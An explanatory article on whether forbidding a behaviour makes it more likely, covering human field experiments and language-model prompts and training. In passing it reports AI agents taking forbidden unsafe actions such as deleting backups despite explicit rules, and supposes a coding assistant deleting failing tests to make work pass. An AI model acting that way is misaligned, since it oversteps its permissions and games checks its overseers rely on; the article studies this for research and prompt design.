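# When forbidding a behavior makes it more likely, in people and in language models

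## What it means for a prohibition to backfire

A prohibition is a message that names an act and forbids it, such as a no-littering sign, a contract clause or an instruction to a chatbot. Sometimes a prohibition backfires, and the act becomes more common rather than rarer. In *The reversal effect of prohibition signs* (2011), Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg found that in a littered alley in Groningen, the Netherlands, 61% of people collecting their bicycles discarded an unwanted flyer when there was no sign, and 70% did so when there was a no-littering sign. In *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor*, Cho (2026) gave a physics-quiz chatbot a list of praise phrases never to use, and the chatbot praised more.

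Neither result is strong on its own. Keizer and colleagues compared two groups of 150 people, did not assign them at random, and reached significance at the 5% level only with a one-tailed test, which looks for a change only in the predicted direction. Cho tested the chatbot on scripted students that Cho invented, and gives no figures for the increase. But both studies make the relevant comparison, between behavior with the prohibition and behavior without it.

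A prohibition backfires when it makes the forbidden act more frequent than the no-message baseline, which is how often the act occurs when nobody mentions it. Communication researchers have a wider term, the boomerang effect, which a chapter in *Communication Yearbook 33* defines as a message producing the opposite of the attitude or behavior its makers intended.

Failure to comply is different from backfiring and much more ordinary. The forbidden act still occurs, but no more often than it would have with no message. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked language models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37–71% of cases, the models repeated the answer they had given to the question without the "not". These were negated questions rather than prohibitions, and the models did poorly on them. But the "not" still moved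 the models in the right direction, because the repeated answer was defined as the one they gave without it, making the baseline rate 100%.

A violation rate cannot show whether a prohibition backfired unless it is compared with the rate in the same situation without the prohibition. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) reports that AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, took an unsafe action in 12.9% of trials despite an explicit rule against it. One scenario, the deletion of backups, accounted for 83 of the 116 violations. In scenarios with no such rule, the agents took the unsafe action in 81.0% of trials. The difference between the two rates does not show the effect of the rules, because the scenarios with rules were different from those without, and the researchers never tested the same scenario both ways. The rules could have greatly reduced unsafe actions,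 had no effect, or increased them.

When a prompt tells an image generator to leave something out, the generator can fail to comply or the instruction can backfire. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports both outcomes after researchers added "without" and the name of an unwanted object to prompts. In some cases, the object was in the original picture and stayed, which is failure to comply. In others, the object was absent from the original picture and appeared after the phrase was added, which is backfiring. On the paper's score for keeping the object out, where higher is better, the original prompts got 14.38 and the prompts with the added phrase got 3.88.

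### The three conditions a test needs

Researchers can tell whether a prohibition backfired by comparing it with saying nothing about the act. This comparison doesn't show why it backfired, because a prohibition both names the act and forbids it. To separate the effects of naming and forbidding, researchers need a third condition, a neutral mention, which names the act without forbidding or recommending it.

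Suppose a researcher asks a language model to describe a harbor and counts the answers that contain the word "gull". In the no-message condition, the model receives only this request. In the neutral-mention condition, the request follows the sentence "An earlier question in this series was about gulls." In the prohibition condition, it follows "Do not mention gulls." In this invented example, the word appears in 2% of answers with no message, 10% after the neutral mention and 6% after the prohibition.

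The prohibition backfired, since 6% is more than 2%. Yet the word "not" helped, since 6% is less than 10%. The total effect splits into the effect of naming and the effect of forbidding:

$$p_{\text{prohibition}} - p_{\text{none}} = (p_{\text{mention}} - p_{\text{none}}) + (p_{\text{prohibition}} - p_{\text{mention}})$$

Naming gulls added eight percentage points and forbidding them took four away, so the prohibition left the rate four points higher than saying nothing. A researcher who had left out the no-message condition would have seen a fall from 10% to 6% and wrongly reported that the prohibition works. That researcher would also have missed the practical advice that follows from the full set of numbers, which is not to mention gulls at all. A researcher who had left out the neutral mention would have seen a rise from 2% to 6% and might have wrongly concluded that the model takes "do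 not" for "do".

Other invented results would call for other readings:

| No message | Neutral mention | Prohibition | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 0% | Full compliance |
| 2% | 10% | 2% | Failure to comply: forbidding only cancels the effect of naming |
| 2% | 10% | 6% | Backfire: naming outweighs forbidding |
| 2% | 10% | 13% | Backfire: forbidding adds to the effect of naming |
| 2% | 2% | 6% | Backfire from forbidding alone |

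In people, the effect in the last row could come from reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that a rule has threatened. Someone who had no interest in gulls may become interested after hearing that gulls are off limits.

Comparing rates this low also requires large samples. With 1,000 answers in each condition, 2% and 6% are 20 and 60 answers, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. With 150 answers in each, they are 3 and 9, a difference chance could easily produce.

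Few experiments have all three conditions. *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (Cialdini, Demaine et al., 2006), the best-known field study of prohibitions, compared four signs against stealing petrified wood but had no condition without a sign. A neutral mention is also hard to write. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026), the "mention" condition tells the model to include the word that is otherwise forbidden, which makes it a request rather than a neutral mention. The study does have a useful fourth condition, a ban on something unrelated, which detects changes caused merely by adding a "do not" sentence to the prompt.

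The cleanest human version of the design comes from research on misinformation, where a correction, like a prohibition, has to mention the thing it rejects. In the first of three experiments in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) showed some people obscure claims without saying whether they were true, showed others only a fact-check that repeated each claim and marked it true or false, and showed a control group nothing. They measured belief a week later. Results varied somewhat across the three experiments, which had 1,718 participants in total, but overall, people who had seen a false claim only in its correction did not believe it more than people who had never seen it. Ecker and colleagues also point out that an earlier study, often cited as evidence of backfire, had no such control group. Older participants in that study misremembered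 myths as facts, but the study did not measure what they would have believed if they had been shown nothing.

### How a language model chooses its next word

A language model is a program that takes text and computes, for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. These probabilities add up to 1. After "The capital of France is", "Paris" gets most of the probability, and thousands of other tokens share the rest. The program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

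When a word consists of several tokens, their probabilities multiply. In the notation of Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, a word X made of the tokens x₁ to x_T has, after a context c, the probability

$$p(X \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})$$

If the first half of a word has probability 0.2, and the second half has probability 0.9 given the first, the whole word has probability 0.18.

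A prohibition adds words to the text, and any change to the text can shift these numbers. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gives a model questions with one obvious answer, asking each once plainly and once with an instruction not to use the obvious word. The probability that the answer begins with that word is P₀ in the plain version and P₁ in the version with the ban. Only the exact word counts, so "Parisian" does not count as "Paris". The ban worked to some degree if P₁ is lower than P₀, and backfired if P₁ is higher. Neither Rana nor Mann and colleagues include a neutral mention, which would name the thing without forbidding it, so their comparisons can show a backfire but not how much of it comes from the naming and how much from the forbidding.

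Researchers can measure backfire by counting words in a model's finished answers or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to words, and the two measures can disagree. If a word's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, it has become a hundred times more likely, but a thousand answers would still probably not contain it. The count also depends on how the system picks words from the probabilities. If it always picks the most probable word, a rise from 2% to 6% changes nothing a user could see, while a rise from 45% to 55% against a single rival word changes every answer.

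### Where a prohibition can reach a model

The probabilities come from the model's parameters, billions of numbers that developers set by training and normally leave fixed while people use the model. So a prohibition can act on a model in two ways. In a prompt, it is part of the text that the model is continuing. The parameters don't change, so the prohibition has no influence once it is removed. In training, the text or the score changes the parameters, and the effect carries over into later conversations that don't contain the prohibition.

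Most users encounter the problem in prompts. A user can type a prohibition into a single request, or a developer can put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation and that the user usually never sees. For instance, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, gave a purchasing assistant a system prompt with a regulation that ruled out uncertified vendors for purchases over $1,000, and ran the same assistant without the regulation as a baseline. Testing a prompt takes little effort, since the three conditions are three versions of a text given to one model.

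The other three routes go through training. The first stage, pretraining, uses an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. At each position, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the word that actually comes next a little more probable. It treats a prohibition like any other text, as something to imitate rather than obey. Training on the sentence "Never paste a password into a chat window" makes the model better at producing that sentence, including the words "paste a password into a chat window" after "Never". Only an experiment can show whether the model also becomes more or less likely to paste passwords, because that depends on how learning from one text spreads to others.

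Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often using the same word-by-word adjustment. A developer can convey a prohibition through examples of good conduct, such as a harmful request followed by a refusal. The developer can also use warning-framed data, which shows the bad content itself with a label marking it as something to avoid. With warning-framed data, the forbidden content is among the words that training may make more probable.

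In reinforcement learning, the model may have no sentence to imitate. It generates answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A prohibition here is a penalty that lowers the score when the forbidden act occurs. The penalty need not name the act, so it may avoid the risk of suggesting it. But the penalty can directly discourage the act only after the model has committed it during training, and only if the scorer detects it.

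Testing whether a prohibition backfires in training takes far more compute than changing a prompt, because it requires training several copies of a model. If the prohibition is in text, one copy is trained on data without it, one on data that mentions the act neutrally, and one on data that contains the prohibition. If the prohibition is a penalty without words, a neutral mention has no obvious equivalent, so the comparison is between a copy trained with the penalty and a copy trained without it.

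OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit that passed through three of these four places. After the company released GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to reinforcement learning, where a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality tended to favor answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. It also found many such words in the fine-tuning data of a later model, GPT-5.5. The company dropped the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before these changes, so OpenAI added a prohibition to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about system prompts, reproduces the rule, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception when the creatures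 are clearly relevant.

The goblin instructions in Codex, which list six creatures it must not mention, are a natural candidate for the three-condition test. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without these instructions, which supplies the no-message condition. It did not publish counts of creature mentions for either version.

### Three views

Researchers who study social norms, including Cialdini and colleagues, have given reasons to think that a prohibition can backfire by suggesting that many people are doing the forbidden thing, which may lead others to do it too. A second view, from the psychology of thought suppression, is that naming an act makes it more likely, because people have to keep a thing in mind to avoid it, and so it returns more readily. This effect is known as ironic rebound, and *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* reviews the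 field's standard experiment, in which people try not to think about a white bear. A third view is that prohibitions usually work and backfire only in special circumstances.

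## The view that a prohibition advertises rule-breaking

People rarely put up signs against things that nobody does, so a visitor who sees a no-littering sign can infer that people litter there. On the view that prohibitions advertise rule-breaking, this inference makes the visitor more likely to litter, and the word "don't" contributes little to the effect.

Prominent signs at Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona used to say that the park was losing 14 tons of petrified wood to theft each year, "mostly a small piece at a time". Cialdini and colleagues thought the signs were a mistake because the park's managers wanted visitors to disapprove of the thefts but were also telling every new arrival that many earlier visitors had taken some wood.

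### Focus theory

The reasoning behind this view comes from the focus theory of normative conduct, which Cialdini and others developed around 1990. The theory distinguishes descriptive norms, or what people commonly do, from injunctive norms, or what people commonly approve or disapprove of. Descriptive norms influence people by giving them evidence about what works. If everyone in an unfamiliar café orders at the counter, that is probably how to get coffee. Injunctive norms influence people through the prospect of approval or disapproval. Someone may carry an empty can for a mile because other walkers would frown if they saw it dropped.

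The two norms usually agree, but they conflict when many people do something that most people condemn, such as cheating on taxes. According to focus theory, a norm directly affects behavior only while a person is paying attention to it. So a message can change what people do without giving them new information, by drawing their attention to one norm rather than the other.

When misconduct is common, the practical advice is for campaigners to emphasize that people disapprove of it and avoid mentioning how common it is. Cialdini and colleagues give several examples of campaigners doing the opposite, including American officials who announced that more than three million young people smoked. Such announcements are meant to alarm people, but a teenager can also conclude from them that smoking is normal.

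Focus theory also supports the use of explicit prohibitions. Psychologists have found in many settings that people give more attention and weight to negative information than to positive information, so Cialdini and colleagues expected negative wording to strengthen whichever norm a message was about. "Please don't take the wood" should reduce theft more than "Please leave the wood", because it draws more attention to disapproval. But a negative statement that many other visitors have taken wood should increase theft, because it draws more attention to the thefts.

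### The Petrified Forest experiment

The researchers tested these predictions on 2,655 visitors over five weekends. They put three-foot-square signs at the start of paths at three popular sites and laid 20 pieces of petrified wood in set places along each path. After two hours a researcher counted the missing pieces, replaced them and changed the sign. The wood came from the park's "conscience pile" of pieces that remorseful visitors have mailed back.

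Each sign had its own picture. The explicit prohibition showed one visitor stealing wood, with a red circle and bar over the hand. The sign about past thefts showed three visitors taking wood, and nothing in the picture marked this as wrong. The two positively worded signs showed people admiring and photographing the wood. The paper gives the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of pieces:

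| Main wording of the sign | Pieces taken | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Please don't remove the petrified wood from the park" | 5 of 300 | 1.67% |
| "Please leave petrified wood in the park" | 16 of 300 | 5.33% |
| "The vast majority of past visitors have left the petrified wood" | 15 of 300 | 5.00% |
| "Many past visitors have removed the petrified wood" | 19 of 240 | 7.92% |

The last sign has a smaller total because a rainstorm stopped one of its sessions.

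The explicit prohibition worked best. Visitors took about a third as many pieces after seeing it as after seeing the positive request to leave the wood, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. The sign named the theft, forbade it and showed a picture of it, so its success suggests that naming and forbidding an act isn't enough to make people do it.

Visitors took the most wood after seeing the sign about past thefts, which described what other people had done and mentioned the damage but did not forbid anything. So the experiment, which writers often cite as proof that prohibitions backfire, is evidence about a different kind of message. The park's own signs both condemned theft and stated its scale. The experiment did not test that combination, because no sign both said "Please don't remove the wood" and described the many past thefts.

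The evidence against the sign about past thefts is also weaker than its fame suggests. Cialdini and colleagues found that the effect of negative wording depended on whether the sign made a request or described past visitors (interaction p = .007). Negative wording lowered theft by 3.7 percentage points in requests and raised it by 2.9 points in descriptions, but only the reduction was statistically significant by itself. The increase, from 5.00% to 7.92%, had a p-value of .166, so a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six if the wording had no effect.

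The sign about past thefts did significantly worse than the other three combined (7.92% against 4.00%, p = .012), but those three include the highly successful prohibition. Against the two positively worded signs alone, the figures are 19 of 240 pieces and 31 of 600, a gap that chance would produce about one time in eight.

Even these calculations overstate the evidence, because they treat each piece of wood as an independent case. One visitor can take four pieces, and a child who sees a parent take one may take another. The tests used 1,140 pieces, but each sign was up for only 12 to 15 two-hour sessions. One family could account for much of the difference between 15 pieces and 19.

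The researchers also didn't measure attention in the park, although the theory is about attention. They showed the signs to 72 college students and asked how each would affect their thinking. On a scale from 0 to 6, students rated the negative request at 3.6 for making them think about approval and disapproval, and the positive request at 2.9. For making them think about what visitors actually do, they rated the negative description at 4.0 and the positive one at 3.2. The differences fit the theory, but the ratings are students' guesses about their own reactions.

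### The missing baseline

The 2006 paper gives no figure for theft without a sign, but *Yes!*, a later popular book that Cialdini co-wrote, does. In the passage quoted in Isegoria's blog post *Everybody Else is Stealing Petrified Wood* (2009), visitors took 2.92% of the pieces when there was no sign. The book concludes that the sign about past thefts almost tripled theft.

There is some reason to trust the figure. Five sessions on each of five weekends at three sites make 75 sessions. The four signs account for 60 of them, counting the one that rain interrupted at all three sites, which leaves 15, enough for a fifth condition. The percentage also corresponds exactly to 7 pieces out of 240, and no whole number of pieces out of 300 would round to it.

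If 7 of 240 pieces were stolen when there was no sign, the sign about past thefts did do worse than no sign. If the pieces are treated as independent, chance would produce a gap as large as 19 against 7 about 2% of the time. But on these figures three of the four signs did worse than none, including the one saying that the vast majority of visitors had left the wood alone. This fits poorly with focus theory, which predicts that a sign describing honesty as normal will reduce theft. The most likely explanation is chance, because neither positively worded sign differs reliably from no sign. The theft rate was lower with the prohibition than with no sign (5 of 300 pieces against 7 of 240), but the difference is too small to show that the prohibition reduced theft.

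The 2.92% theft rate without a sign is also not a true no-message baseline, because visitors on every path had come through a park whose own signs announced the 14 tons. An additional sign about past thefts would have told them little that was new, but it could have reminded them of the thefts just as they were about to walk past loose wood, which fits a theory about attention.

Retellings mostly leave out these qualifications. A caption in a Macmillan psychology textbook states that visitors took more wood with the sign than without one. Smithsonian Magazine's *Another Weird Facet of America's Strangest National Park* describes the 2006 study as showing that the park's messages about the amount of stolen wood led people to take more. The researchers thought so, but they tested their own sign, not the park's.

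Unlike the famous experiment in the same park, a separate one found that a sign could reduce theft. *Reducing and understanding petrified wood theft at Petrified Forest National Park* compared normal conditions with three additions: a sign, a signed pledge and a uniformed volunteer. The theft rate was 2.1% under normal conditions and about 1.4% with any of the three, a significant reduction. The sign explicitly told visitors not to steal even one small piece, but it also said that 99% of visitors stole nothing, threatened a fine, and included photographs and a mirror, so the experiment cannot show which part worked.

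That sign came close to presenting misconduct as both rare and disapproved of, as Cialdini and colleagues recommend. They estimate that fewer than 5% of visitors take wood when they have the chance. With about a million visitors a year, even a small percentage causes serious losses, so the park's figure of 14 tons could be accurate and still mislead people about the ordinary visitor.

The park's managers initially kept their signs after hearing the results. Visitors had told rangers in interviews that learning how much wood was being stolen would make them less likely to steal. The disagreement was partly about method, since the visitors were predicting their own behavior and the experiment had counted missing wood. According to Smithsonian Magazine, messages there now emphasize the park's beauty and trust in visitors.

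### Signs on the sequoia trails

In *The impact of normative message types on off-trail hiking* (2006), Winter, one of the researchers on the Petrified Forest study, repeated the four-sign design with a different offense and included a condition with no added sign. The signs stood beside four trails in Sequoia and Kings Canyon National Parks in California, where hikers who leave the path damage the ground around the giant trees. Cameras recorded 2,838 observations of hikers in two-hour sessions that Winter randomly assigned to mornings or afternoons.

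The four signs ranked in the same order as in Arizona. After "Please don't go off the established paths and trails", 5.1% of hikers left the trail. The figure was 11.8% after the sign about the vast majority who had stayed on it, 15.9% after the positive request to stay on it, and 18.7% after the sign about the many who had gone off it. All four signs did better than no added sign. Where Winter had added none, 30.9% of hikers left the trail, according to *Shaping Pro-Environment Behaviors*, a summary of psychological research for environmental managers.

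The 30.9% fits the study's other numbers. The same summary reports that 83% of all hikers stayed on the trail, so 17% left it, which is close to the 16.5% average of the five rates above. Winter also describes the sign about past offenders as the worst of the four messages, but doesn't claim that it was worse than no added sign. As in Arizona, the parks' ordinary signs stayed up throughout, so the 30.9% is the rate with only those signs in place.

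The same wording worked best in both parks, and the same wording worked worst, but the results differ on whether the worst wording does harm. One possible reason is that hikers learned more from their signs than visitors to the Petrified Forest did. Someone may wander off a path without knowing that this breaks a rule or hurts a tree, and all four of the hikers' signs made at least one of these clear. At the Petrified Forest, rangers told people at the entrance that removing anything was illegal, so another sign could teach them little about the rule and might mainly affect their view of other visitors.

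The results may also differ because people already think leaving the trail is more common than stealing wood. Nearly a third of hikers left the trail when there was no added sign, and they did so in plain sight, so a sign saying that many hikers had done this added little to what others could already see. Few visitors take petrified wood, and those who do take it discreetly, so a sign about many thieves could change a visitor's beliefs much more. No experiment has tested either explanation by varying what visitors knew beforehand. The disagreement may also be due to chance, since the Arizona comparison is based on only 26 missing pieces.

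Managers of outdoor sites already tend to use negatively worded commands, the form that did best in both parks. Winter, Cialdini and colleagues (1998), in *An analysis of normative messages in signs at recreation settings*, found that the great majority of messages were commands and that most were negatively worded.

### Prohibitions among visible violations

A message can draw attention to rule-breaking without mentioning it if the surroundings already show that people break the rule. Keizer and colleagues tested this idea in the Groningen alley, where they found more littering with a no-littering sign than without one. They reasoned that a prohibition sign reminds people of a rule, which makes them notice whether others are following it. The sign should therefore help in a clean alley, but in a littered one it should draw attention to the litter as evidence that nobody cares.

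Cyclists found the flyers on their handlebars, and the alley had no trash cans, so they could obey the rule only by taking the flyer away. The researchers also ran a second set of tests with graffiti in place of litter and a no-graffiti sign in place of the no-littering sign, but still measured littering. The table gives the percentage of people who took the flyer with them, and the p-values come from one-tailed tests:

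| Alley | Sign | Without the sign | With the sign | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Littered | No littering | 39% | 30% | .045 |
| Clean | No littering | 53% | 61% | .174 |
| Graffiti on the walls | No graffiti | 37% | 28% | .046 |
| Clean | No graffiti | 53% | 68% | .035 |

All four differences are in the predicted direction. The graffiti results are the more surprising, because a sign against one offense appeared to increase another. Focus theory explains why people copy a particular act, but it cannot easily explain this result, since graffiti on a wall does not show that people drop flyers. Keizer and colleagues explain it with goal-framing theory, which holds that people's wish to behave appropriately competes with their wishes for comfort and gain. The wish to behave appropriately is normally the weakest of the three and depends on support from other people. Seeing evidence that others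 ignore one rule weakens this wish, which makes people less likely to follow other rules too.

Both theories imply the same risk from prohibition signs, but the evidence for that risk is thin. The researchers first compared about 75 people with the sign and 75 without it in the littered alley, and the difference was not significant (p = .092). They then increased each group to 150, and the difference became significant. Their description suggests that they added new people to the original groups rather than starting again. Testing the data twice in this way raises the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 8%. If the groups did overlap, about 40% of the new participants took the flyer away without the sign and 32% with it. That difference is in the predicted direction, but well within what chance could produce. In the graffiti test, too, the first attempt was not significant (p = .198)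 and a larger one was.

Two-tailed tests would also double the p-values of .045 and .046 to about .09. The lack of random assignment matters too, because although the researchers always worked on afternoons with similar weather, each afternoon brought different shoppers.

The theory most directly predicts that the sign's effect depends on the surroundings. The no-littering sign lowered compliance by 9 percentage points in the littered alley and raised it by 8 in the clean one, a gap of 17 points with a standard error of about 10. For the no-graffiti sign, the gap was 24 points with a similar standard error. These gaps are better evidence than the separate comparisons, although both gaps rely on the same 77 people in the clean alley with no sign.

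*Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics* (2014), a critique of the Groningen experiments by other researchers in the same journal, cites a highly similar study in which prohibition signs did not worsen the effect of visible violations. The reversal in the alley is therefore plausible but not established, and it needs a larger, randomized replication.

Keizer and colleagues expect a reversal only where people already know the rule, as they do with littering. This limit may help to explain the sequoia result. Before a "no parking" sign goes up, the cars along the street aren't breaking any rule that drivers know of, so the sign can reduce parking simply by informing people. For rules that people already know, the researchers advise managers to clean up the traces of violations first and not to post prohibitions that nobody enforces.

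### From the message to the belief

A bare prohibition backfires in the way this view describes only if people infer from it that many others do the forbidden thing, and this belief makes them more likely to do it. People didn't need to make that inference in the park experiments, where they were told what past visitors had done, or in the Groningen alley, where they could see the litter.

Cialdini and colleagues mention one study that comes closer to testing the inference. In a program against alcohol use, junior high school students practiced refusing classmates who repeatedly urged them to drink. Afterward, they believed that drinking was more common among their peers than they had thought. The practice itself implied this, since there would be little point in rehearsing a refusal if offers were rare. The result does not show that the students drank more.

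Keizer and colleagues make a similar point about neighborhood watch signs, which urge people to follow the rules but also convey that crime is a problem in the area. Such a sign can weaken its own message even on a clean street. But visitors who saw "Please don't remove the petrified wood" could also have inferred that theft was common, and they took the fewest pieces. Either they did not infer this, or the sign's disapproval had a stronger effect on them.

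There is better evidence that beliefs about others can make people more or less likely to do something. *Shaping Pro-Environment Behaviors* describes a hotel experiment in which researchers placed cards with different messages in 260 guest rooms. When the card invited guests to join their fellow citizens in helping the environment, 41% reused their towels, compared with about 31% for appeals to the environment or future generations and about 20% for an appeal to help the hotel save energy.

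The clearest case of the same information improving some people's behavior and worsening others' is a study of household electricity use. For *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007), Schultz, Nolan and colleagues left notes at about 290 homes in San Marcos, California, giving each household's recent electricity use and the neighborhood average. Households that had used more than the average cut their use by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day, while those that had used less increased theirs by 0.89.

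For half the homes, the researchers added a hand-drawn face to the note, smiling if the household used less than the average and frowning if it used more. With the smiling face, the low users' increase shrank to 0.24 kilowatt-hours a day, not statistically distinguishable from no change. The high users still cut their use, by 1.72 kilowatt-hours a day. In the terms of focus theory, the average conveyed a descriptive norm and the face added an injunctive one, which was enough to stop the low users from treating their good performance as permission to relax.

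All the households learned the average, so the study has no group that received no message. Unusually low use tends to rise again by itself, for instance when a family comes back from vacation, and this could account for part of the 0.89 kilowatt-hour increase. But it should have affected both groups of low users equally, so it cannot explain the 0.65 kilowatt-hour difference made by the smiling face. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that approval helps than that learning the average does harm. Since the notes forbade nothing, the experiment supports the view's account of how people respond to information about others but doesn't show that prohibitions convey such information.

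### What the view predicts for language models

For language models, the view predicts that harm comes from implying that an act is common, not from the word "don't". Suppose a developer worries that a coding assistant will delete failing tests instead of fixing the program. The instruction "Do not delete failing tests" should make deletions rarer than with no message. The statement "Coding assistants often delete failing tests" should make them more frequent. If the developer puts both sentences in the prompt, the assistant should delete more tests than with the instruction alone.

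A fourth prompt, "Coding assistants almost never delete failing tests", would help to separate this view from the idea that merely naming an act makes it more likely. It names the act as clearly as the sentence with "often", so the two should have about the same effect if naming is what matters. If implied prevalence matters, "often" should produce more deletions.

A model could respond this way without wanting to fit in, because a statement in the text it is continuing about what assistants usually do is evidence about what this assistant will do. By the same reasoning, training texts that describe AI misbehavior as common should do more harm than texts that merely forbid it.

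The Groningen experiments suggest also testing the same prohibition in different surroundings. A developer could set up two versions of a project, one with an orderly history and one in which earlier contributors repeatedly deleted failing tests, and run the assistant in each with and without the instruction not to delete tests. The results would show whether the instruction helps in the orderly project and backfires in the other.

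OpenAI instructed Codex never to talk about goblins, without saying how often models mention them. On this view, the instruction should have reduced the mentions, but adding that earlier models had brought up goblins all the time would have risked increasing them.

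## The view that naming a forbidden act brings it on

A person can slip into a forbidden act without believing that anyone else does it. A dinner host who has resolved not to mention a guest's divorce may bring it up anyway. Ironic rebound could explain such a slip, and reactance could explain deliberate rule-breaking, both without relying on descriptive norms.

### The white-bear experiments

Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987), in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, had 34 students sit alone with a tape recorder and say whatever came to mind. For five minutes, half of them tried not to think of a white bear and rang a bell each time they failed. For the next five minutes they tried to think of one, again ringing the bell each time. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order. The table gives the average number of times the bear came up in each five-minute period,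 counting both bell rings and spoken mentions:

| Order of tasks | While trying not to think of the bear | While trying to think of it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression first | 6.3 | 22.1 |
| Suppression second | 7.3 | 16.4 |

The students could not suppress the thought of the bear, which returned more than once a minute. It nearly always came back when a student had finished a sentence and fallen silent. While they were talking about something else, they could mostly avoid it.

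Students who had first suppressed the thought later produced about a third more bear thoughts than students who had been free to think of the bear from the start (22.1 versus 16.4), a statistically significant difference. This result, the ironic rebound, made the experiment famous.

The white bear experiment had no group that heard nothing about bears. Few people think of white bears unprompted, so the baseline without any message must be close to zero, and telling students not to think of one almost certainly backfired. But a passing remark about bears might have had the same effect. Students also had far fewer bear thoughts when trying to avoid them than when trying to have them, so the word "not" had a large effect.

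The rebound appeared only after the researchers had lifted the ban and asked participants to think of the bear, so it doesn't show a prohibition failing while in force. *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) also discusses a flaw in the comparison. One group tried to think of the bear in the first five minutes and the other in the second five, so tiredness or practice could have affected the totals.

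Wegner and colleagues thought the rebound came from the way people distract themselves. A student trying not to think of the bear looks at the light switch, finds it dull, remembers the task and moves on to the carpet. Each object becomes linked to the bear because the student used it as a distraction, and the room is soon full of reminders.

If so, a single distraction should leave fewer reminders behind. In a second experiment, with 49 usable recordings, the researchers told some students to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind. When these students later tried to think of the bear, it came up 21 times on average, compared with about 34 times for students who had suppressed it without the car and 15 for those who had not yet suppressed it. The car reduced this rebound but did not reliably help students while they were trying not to think of the bear.

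### The search for the forbidden thought

Wegner later proposed a more general explanation, ironic process theory, in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994). In this theory, avoiding a thought takes two mental processes. The operating process is a conscious, effortful search for other things to think about. The monitoring process is unconscious, takes little effort, and checks whether the forbidden thought is coming back. Because it has to search for that thought, it keeps the thought close to awareness.

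Normally the operating process is stronger than the monitor, and the person succeeds. But tiredness, hurry or a second task takes attention away from the operating process while the monitor keeps running. The theory therefore predicts that the attempt will succeed in easy conditions and backfire in hard ones. Psychologists call the added demand mental load, and they typically create it by having people hold a long number in memory.

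*How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing* (Wegner, 2009) reviews experiments that extend the theory from thoughts to words and movements. Among people who had to answer quickly in a word-association task, those trying to suppress a word blurted it out more often than those trying to concentrate on it. Golfers told not to overshoot the hole overshot it more often under mental load. People holding a weight on a string who tried to keep it from swinging in one direction often saw it swing that way, especially while counting backward from 1,000 by threes.

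One experiment in Wegner's review comes close to testing a prohibition on speech. A speaker described a triangle to a listener while a larger one was visible only to the speaker. Calling the first triangle "small" would reveal that there was another. Speakers told to keep the larger triangle secret were more likely to say "small triangle" than speakers given no such instruction. Both groups knew about the larger triangle without the instruction, so the result is harder to attribute to naming alone, although the instruction must still have drawn attention to that triangle.

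The step from thinking of an act to doing it is also shortest in speech. Someone with the word "small" in mind can say it before noticing. A visitor to the Petrified Forest who is thinking about theft still has to bend down, pick up a piece of wood and hide it, with time to reconsider at each stage. Ironic process theory mainly predicts slips, and people rarely steal by accident, so the theory is consistent with the finding that "Please don't remove the petrified wood" was the most effective of the four signs there.

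### Thoughts during and after suppression

Wang and colleagues combined 31 studies to see whether the theory's predictions held up. They measured each effect in standard deviations, with a positive number meaning that people who suppressed a thought had it more, or had it closer to mind, than people who concentrated on it:

| When researchers measured the thought | Number of comparisons | Average effect |
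|---|---|---|
| During suppression, without load | 35 | −1.38 |
| During suppression, under load | 7 | +0.34 |
| After suppression | 41 | +0.19 |

Without a mental load, people had the thought much less when suppressing it than when concentrating on it. Under load, they had it more when suppressing it, as the theory predicts. The rebound afterward was small, and it was no longer distinguishable from zero when Wang and colleagues corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. They caution that the correction is unreliable when results vary as much as these do. An earlier meta-analysis, also titled *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, had found a small to moderate rebound.

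None of these numbers compares a prohibition with saying nothing. Some experiments include people who are free to think about anything, but Wang and colleagues left those comparisons out because, in Wegner's theory, suppression and concentration are both efforts that can go wrong, and free thought is not. That makes sense for testing the theory, but it makes the −1.38 less impressive as evidence about prohibitions than it looks, since anyone asked to think about a thing for five minutes will think about it a lot. The +0.34 is more striking, because people under load had the forbidden thought closer to mind than people who were trying to think of it.

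That reversal rests on seven comparisons with 355 participants in all, and load may not have caused it. Five of the seven used indirect measures, such as how much a word slows a person down when naming the color of its letters, and all five effects were positive. The other two asked people to report their own thoughts, and both effects were negative. All but one of the comparisons without load also relied on self-reports. The exception used an indirect measure and showed a large positive effect of 0.99.

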